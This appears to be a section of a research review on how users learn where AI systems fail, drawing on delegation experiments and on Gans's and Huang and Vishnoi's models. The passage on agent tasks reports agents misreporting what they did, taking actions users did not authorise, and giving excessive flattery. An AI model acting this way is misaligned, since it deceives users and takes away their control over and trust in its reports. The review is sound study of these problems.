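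According to these predictions, people change their estimate 46 percent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a right one. The difference makes sense when the observed question is easy. People learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry from seeing it correctly answer a basic question about colours, but if it gets that question wrong, they doubt its knowledge of chemistry too.

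Such inferences can be wrong even between very similar questions. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle of the same kind with different starting positions, but it got that one wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality. A person who could do that could almost certainly recognise which of two short stories described something clearly wrong, but the model failed to.

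A more capable AI can therefore be worse for its user. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Users of the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic. Users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If there is one task of each kind, and a success gains 1 and a failure loses 2 as in the worked example, the first model gains its user 1. A user who gives the second model all three tasks gains 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

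It is less clear whether this happens with real models. The researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' results, giving more weight to misplaced confidence as mistakes became more harmful. GPT-4, the most capable, scored best when a user needed 50 or 90 percent confidence to delegate. At 99 percent, where a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, it scored worst, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392.

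This striking conclusion rests on a small difference. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. On average, they gave each model a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 only one or two points higher. The calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions and the small language model's predictions instead of people's own estimates. It also scores each model relative to its own number of errors, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer of them. The more reliable finding is that one example hardly helped people identify either model's failures.

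### Projecting human difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people form expectations of an AI as they would of a person, which it calls human projection. Someone who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics, and someone who solves a hard problem can probably do the easy ones too. People apply the same reasoning to AI, even where the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

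They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The version of ChatGPT they used, based on GPT-3.5, got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people. Its failures were not correlated with how hard the problems were for people. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the experiment was about what people believe.

In one group, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, and in another, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. For every 10 points by which a problem was harder for people, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The correct drop for ChatGPT was close to zero, so people expected the AI to differ from a human only about half as much as they should have.

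The participants then saw a result on a different problem. They lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem. These updates would be sensible if they were judging a human, but difficulty was irrelevant for this AI, so a user who relied on it would look for the error boundary in the wrong place.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) finds something similar for choices without a right answer, such as how to share money with another person. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

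More experience might correct these beliefs. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded each time. Half of the problems had a blue label and were easy for people, and half had a green label and were hard. The success rates were these:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue problems (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
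| Green problems (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

The best plan is to give the blue problems to the human and the green ones to the AI, but projection leads people away from it. Someone who sees the AI do much better on the hard problems concludes that it has more ability, and so expects it to do better on the easy ones too. In the economists' model, people who reason this way end up giving the AI everything or nothing, no matter how long they keep learning.

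The experiment presented the same AI in two ways. One version had a name, typed out its answers and came with descriptions of what it "did". The other was a neutral "black box". At the end, 34 percent of participants with the humanlike AI chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent with the black box. Fewer participants with the humanlike AI chose the best plan, 55 percent compared with 73 percent.

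Some of these mistakes would have happened without projection. A participant who gave half of the 30 blue problems to the AI and half to the human would have had about a 30 percent chance of seeing the AI do at least as well as the human, just by luck. The mistake also reduced success only slightly, since using the AI for everything yields 13.2 successes in 20 problems on average and the best plan yields 14.4. The evidence for projection is therefore the gap between the two presentations, about 20 people in one group and 9 in the other.

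This experiment made learning easier than it normally is. The coloured labels showed participants which two groups to compare, and they saw the result of each choice immediately. After 60 rounds, between a quarter and nearly half of participants still didn't choose the best plan.

### Mistakes no person would make

An odd mistake can also drive users away from an AI that usually works. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. In each one, Dewey had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer, but only some of the misunderstandings were reasonable. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, explaining where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than recommending baby food.

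Parents who saw unreasonable mistakes lost 80 percent more confidence in the chatbot, Dewey, on the main measure of belief than parents who saw reasonable ones, although other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to articles, 39 percent of those who saw unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of those who saw reasonable ones. Few parents in either group actually used it, 1.3 percent (about 6 people) in the first and 3.3 percent (about 15) in the second. Most of Dewey's answers are good, so the parents who turned away because of how its mistakes looked were probably giving up something useful.

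A newer experiment found a weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

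Participants bid less after seeing more failures, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. But on a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants reacted more negatively to failures on easy diagrams. Perhaps these failures lowered their expectations, but they didn't act on that when bidding. They had also seen ten results instead of one, in an order that made the pattern easy to notice.

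The bids changed surprisingly little with the number of failures. If the tool had succeeded as often as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. But the participants had to write their own descriptions of the new diagrams, so they had good reason to expect lower success rates.

An average bid also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. After five failures on complex diagrams, someone who had learned the pattern would bid nearly 50 cents on simple diagrams and nothing on complex ones. Someone who had noticed only the 50 percent success rate would bid 25 cents on every diagram. Both would average about 25 cents over an equal number of simple and complex diagrams.

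Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept failures on easy tasks as long as they can tell where the tool will fail. They propose testing this by making the pattern of errors harder to notice or by spreading the errors at random, and they expect people to cut back their use more when the errors lack a clear pattern than when the pattern is unhumanlike. Such a test would compare fixed and random failures directly. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

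### From short games to long agent tasks

Most studies of people using present-day agents haven't examined how users learn where an agent fails. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examined trust and control among 20 university students who used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. They were unhappy mainly because the agent did things they wouldn't have authorised, not because it made errors. Five different tasks would also have been too few to reveal where an agent regularly fails.

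The games' results are hard to apply, most obviously because learning took so many rounds. Marvin's player needed about 45 rounds to learn a rule about two features out of three. If each round were a task that takes a person two hours, that would be 90 hours of delegated work. Few users would repeat one kind of task that often before the agent was updated.

Users of agents also get much worse feedback than Marvin's players, who found out after every object how their choice had turned out. Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Mittal and colleagues identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about agents, and 10 percent of these involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. A user who misses such a failure counts it as a success and learns the wrong rule about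 where the agent fails.

Users may not recall even the failures they notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent hadn't met their expectations, and only 36 described a specific failure. Their answers covered 14 of the study's 23 kinds of failure. When the same people later read short scenarios, at least one person recognised each of the 23 kinds from experience. How often people recalled a kind of failure did not correlate with how many had experienced it. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apologies had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

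That study excluded cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task, and users may remember those better. Still, a user who relies on memory to decide what to delegate has probably forgotten some of the agent's failures. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving users a scratchpad that records and summarises the errors they have seen, which might let them handle a more complicated boundary between what the AI gets right and what it gets wrong. For an agent, even a simple log of each request, its result and how the user checked it would help.

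In one respect, agents are easier to learn about than Marvin, because they can leave clues about why they failed. Marvin's player learns only that an answer was wrong. If an agent's user finds that it couldn't open a shared folder, the user can infer from that one failure, without needing 45 rounds, that the agent will fail on every task that needs the folder.

The main lesson about clean boundaries probably carries over, although the size of the effect may not. Users could easily learn the boundaries of some failures in the workplace tests. For example, the terminal agents on ServiceNow's platform always failed when they had to act as another user. Other boundaries have errors on both sides. On CoworkerBench, the models failed more often on checks that depended on other people, but they also failed some that they could have met alone. Someone who tried an agent on a few tasks of each kind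 could easily miss that difference or see it reversed. A published test with thousands of graded checks can reveal it, and users who read the result can apply the rule without discovering it themselves.

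## Gans's model: learning the map of an uneven system

Marvin's players had to find one rule among a dozen or more. The user of a general-purpose AI instead faces reliability that varies from one task to the next. Gans, whose "blind users" appeared in the worked example, models this variation as a map and calculates the value of being able to read it. The model treats AI adoption as an information problem, because users care about reliability on the task at hand but see only an overall measure of quality.

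### Tasks on a line

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that moves up and down at random along the line (as a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers and distant tasks may not. The AI knows the correct answer only at scattered points. It estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next, which is the best guess it can make.

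For a task at distance s from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error of this guess is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{s(X-s)}{X}.$$

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it is X/4. It averages X/6 across the gap, so an AI does worse in wide gaps than in narrow ones.

Using the AI on task x is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q on average, where σ²(x) is the expected error on that task and q is the largest expected error at which the AI is still worth using. Doing without the AI is worth 0. The value of q is high for a rough draft that anyone can correct and low for a legal filing. If a gap is no longer than 4q, every task in it is worth delegating. In a longer gap, only the tasks near the two ends are worth delegating.

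So far, every failure in the model is fixed. The AI draws the same lines between the same known points on every run, so it gives the same answer however often the user repeats a task. The model adds randomness only later, when the user starts testing the AI.

### The bridge

Gans explains the model with a bridge. The known points are its pylons, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose that spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends only 20 percent of the walk on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

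$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A point chosen at random is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one because long gaps take up more room.

If the walker can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres, the bridge is unsafe, although the engineer's figure makes it look safe. A tolerance of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. The average payoff is then 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 on a short span and 1 − 8/6 = −0.33 on a long one. The average weighted by distance is −0.13 per task, so a user who can't see the spans should decline to use the AI. A manager who tested equally many tasks on each kind of span would get +0.17 and adopt the AI, and the workers would then lose 0.13 per task.

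A user who can see the spans gains from the same AI. This user earns 0.13 per task by delegating only the tasks on short spans, counting the tasks they keep as 0. A user who can also see how close each task is to a pylon gains by delegating the tasks within 1.2 metres of either end of a long span too. This user delegates 43 percent of all tasks and earns 0.24 per task.

### When to adopt without seeing the gaps

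In the full model, the known points lie at random along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ. To find the average gap that a user's tasks fall into, written E[X*], Gans uses a formula that holds for any mix of gap lengths:

$$E[X^*] = (1 + \mathrm{CV}^2)\,E[X],$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, and the formula gives 1.36 × 5 = 6.8 metres. For randomly placed points, CV is 1, so the average task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap, or 2/λ. Dividing by 6 gives an average error of 1/(3λ). A blind user should therefore adopt the AI if

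$$q \ge \frac{1}{3\lambda}.$$

Gans writes R for the ratio of the tolerable error to the average error, so the threshold is R = 1. This table gives average payoffs per task, calculated from the model's formulas:

| R | Blind user who always delegates | Blind user who can decline | User who sees the expected error on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

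The last column is always positive because some tasks always lie close enough to a known point. At R = 1, this user delegates about 62 percent of tasks and avoids the rest. Seeing the errors adds the most value at this threshold, because an AI far below it has few tasks worth delegating and one far above it has few worth avoiding. Gans concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough. At R = 1, a review that revealed the expected error on each task would be worth up to 0.34 per task.

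Making the AI more capable shortens the gaps without making them more even. Adding a pylon in the middle of every span would turn the spans of 2 and 8 metres into spans of 1 and 4. The average payoff for a blind user would rise from −0.13 to +0.43, so the AI would become worth adopting. But the walker would still spend 80 percent of the time on the long spans, where the average error would still be four times that on the short ones. Gans gives this as one reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

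### How fast a user can learn the map

Users rarely see the expected error on a task, so they have to learn it by trying. In Gans's model, the user tests the AI on one task at a time and gets a noisy reading of its error on that task. The user also believes that similar tasks have similar errors, and so learns something about neighbouring tasks from each reading. Gans represents this belief as a Gaussian process, which gives every task an estimated error and a variance that measures the user's uncertainty about the estimate.

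If the user always tests the task they are least sure about, the largest remaining variance after t trials, $m_t$, obeys

$$m_t \le \frac{4\sigma_n^2\,\gamma_t}{t - t_0}.$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in one reading, and $t_0$ is the number of trials needed to bring $m_t$ down to that level. The term $\gamma_t$ is the most information that t trials could give about the map. It measures how complex the user believes the map to be, and it grows faster if tasks differ in many ways or if reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

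For a map about as rough as a Brownian motion, halving the bound takes roughly 4 times as many trials if tasks vary in one way, 64 times if they vary in five and 2,000 times if they vary in ten. An accountant who sends an agent the same form every week may therefore be quicker to learn where it fails than someone who gives it a different kind of work every day.

The inequality gives an upper bound on the uncertainty that can remain after t trials. Gans calls this result a "speed limit on mastery", but proving that users can't learn faster would take a lower bound on that uncertainty, which Gans doesn't provide. The formula makes slow learning on complicated maps plausible but doesn't prove it.

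The bound also concerns the user's confidence, not their accuracy. In a Gaussian process, the variance depends on which tasks the user has tried and not on how they turned out. The agent in the earlier example fails on every spreadsheet with hidden columns. A user who thinks all spreadsheets are alike will become confident in their predictions after a few trials, whatever mixture of successes and failures they see, because their idea of similarity ignores hidden columns.

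Real users probably learn less well than the user in Gans's model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found signs that users form one overall impression of an AI and carry it from task to task. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that corrective feedback often leaves people's stated beliefs about an AI unchanged.

### What random failures do to the map

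Gans attributes the noise in a reading to imperfect checks and to differences between tasks that look the same to the user. Chance differences between an agent's runs on the same task add noise too. The map then shows p, the agent's chance of passing each task, and each pass or fail is a reading of p with a variance of p(1 − p). That variance is zero for the fixed-half agent. For the coin-flip agent it is 0.25, so measuring p on a single task with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 runs.

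Noise also weakens what one task teaches about its neighbours. Let r be the correlation between the values of p on two similar tasks. If the agent's average success rate is μ and its agreement between runs is ρ, then a success on one task raises the expected chance of success on the other to

$$\mu + r\rho(1-\mu).$$

When r = 1, this is the earlier formula for repeating the same task. For two tasks with a correlation of 0.6 and an average success rate of 50 percent, one success raises the expected chance of success on the neighbouring task to 80 percent with the fixed-half agent and 70 percent with the mixed agent. With the coin-flip agent it stays at 50 percent. In the worked example, delegation paid off when the chance of success was above 67 percent, so one success justifies delegating another task if its correlation with the first is above 0.33 for the fixed-half agent or above 0.5 for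 the mixed agent.

Running the same task again can overcome a low ρ but not a low r. If neighbouring tasks have nothing in common, even the fixed-half agent's user has to try every task separately, however clear each result is. In the ServiceNow tests, failures clustered by type of task much more for GPT-5.4 than for Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that r varies a great deal between agents.

### The abstention trap

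Testing the most uncertain tasks is risky if a failure does real harm, so Gans also considers a cautious user. This user adds a safety margin to the estimated error, with a larger margin where they are less certain, and delegates only if the total is below q. They learn only from the tasks they delegate.

Suppose an update improves the AI on tasks unlike any this user has tried. The user believes those tasks are unsafe and doesn't delegate them, so they see nothing that would change their mind. As long as they keep to familiar tasks, they don't benefit from the improvement. Gans calls this the abstention trap. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise warns that what workers learn about an AI may be biased and incomplete in high-stakes work, and may become outdated as the AI changes.

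Improvements closer to familiar work can lead users to delegate related tasks too. Suppose a user with q = 1 delegates domestic invoices, where they expect an error of 0.8, but not foreign ones, where their estimate is 1.2 including the safety margin. After an update, the domestic invoices come back with an error of 0.2. If the user applies half of this surprise to foreign invoices, their estimate falls by 0.3, to 0.9, and they start delegating those too. Their estimate for contracts, which they consider unrelated, stays the same.

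Whether staying in the trap is a mistake depends on the stakes. Suppose the payoffs from the worked example apply, the agent used to fail a task every time, an update may have fixed it completely, and the task will come up ten more times. Trying the task again is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 6 chance that the update fixed it. If a failure lost 100 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above 91 percent, and a user who never tried again would usually be right. A safer way to check whether the update worked is to rerun old tasks whose correct results the user already has, if the agent can work on copies.

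Random failures can lead to the same trap without any update. An agent with p = 0.9 on a task is well worth using at the original payoffs, but one user in ten will see it fail on the first run. If those users stop delegating the task for good, they will never discover that the failure was unusual.

Gans assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at anything, so the cautious user misses only the new gains. Real updates can introduce new failures, as in the Marvin example, where a more accurate version lowered the player's earnings. Caution about unfamiliar tasks doesn't protect against these failures, because they can appear in tasks the user already trusts the AI to do.

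### Where the model could be wrong

Gans offers no data and only shows what follows from the model's assumptions. The model doesn't include a way to find the known points of a real AI or measure the gaps between them. As a rough substitute, Gans suggests looking at how widely error rates vary across the categories of a benchmark. A wide spread would suggest that the average may be misleading, but not by how much.

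The exact results also depend on tasks lying on a line. Real tasks differ in many ways at once, so the gaps between known points become regions in a space with more dimensions. A random task is still more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one, so the inspection paradox still holds. But the error in a region depends on its shape and on how answers vary across it, and the doubling of the average gap and the threshold of 1/(3λ) may not hold.

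The model's most doubtful assumption is that benchmarks give every gap equal weight. Users meet gaps in proportion to their length, so benchmarks look too optimistic in the model. A benchmark that drew its tasks from users' actual work would not have this bias. Some benchmarks, such as CoworkerBench, are probably too pessimistic because they leave out the easiest tasks. Users' tasks may also cluster where the AI is strong, since companies have good reason to train their models on popular kinds of work.

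*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), another version of the paper, makes the more careful claim that an organisation does worse than the benchmark predicts if its work is concentrated on the tasks the AI handles worst. It therefore recommends that AI companies publish results by task category, so that each organisation can weight them by its own mix of work.

Results by category would also show which improvements matter. Suppose a developer can add one pylon to a stretch of bridge with one 2-metre span and one 8-metre span. A pylon in the middle of the long span lowers the average span underfoot from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the short span lowers it only to 6.6. The plain average of the three resulting spans is 3.3 metres either way, so a benchmark that weighted the spans equally would give both changes the same score.

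But a success rate for each category doesn't separate fixed failures from random ones, so companies would have to publish results from repeated runs as well.

### When delegation changes the user

In Gans's model, the user learns about the AI but otherwise stays the same. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a user whose skill changes with practice. Skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises when the user does the work and decays when they delegate it. The share of work they delegate rises while the AI performs better than they do and falls while it performs worse.

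If the delegated share, d, is fixed, everyone ends up at the same skill level wherever they start:

$$\frac{1-d}{1-d+\Delta d},$$

where Δ is the rate at which unused skill decays. With Δ = 2, which Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, a person who always delegates a third of their work settles at a skill of 0.5.

When the share of work delegated responds to results, the user eventually either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses their skill. Small differences at the start can decide which happens. Suppose the AI and the user both have a skill of 0.5. If the user starts by delegating a little less than a third of the work, practice makes them better than the AI and they delegate less and less. If they start a little above a third, their skill falls below the AI's, so they delegate more and practise less. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold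 is only 11 percent.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI widens the range of starting points from which users lose skill. They also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI, and delegates at all, will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it, even if the AI helped at first. For users who regain full skill, this disadvantage shrinks towards zero.

These outcomes are extreme partly because the main model assumes that delegated work teaches the user nothing and that unused skill decays to zero. If users learn something from the AI's output, those who delegate everything keep some skill, but there are still two outcomes. Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as stylised and haven't fitted it to data on real people.

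The model also can't distinguish fixed failures from random ones. It allows the AI's performance to vary between tasks, but replaces that variation with a single skill level that gives the same average loss. The fixed-half agent and the coin-flip agent both get a skill of 0.29, so the model makes the same predictions for their users. But if users knew which half of the tasks the fixed-half agent could do, they would delegate only that half and keep practising the other.

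Losing skill would matter most when users check the agent's work, a topic Huang and Vishnoi leave for future research. A user who can no longer do a task may also be unable to tell when the agent has done it badly, and further trials would then make the user's map of the agent less accurate.
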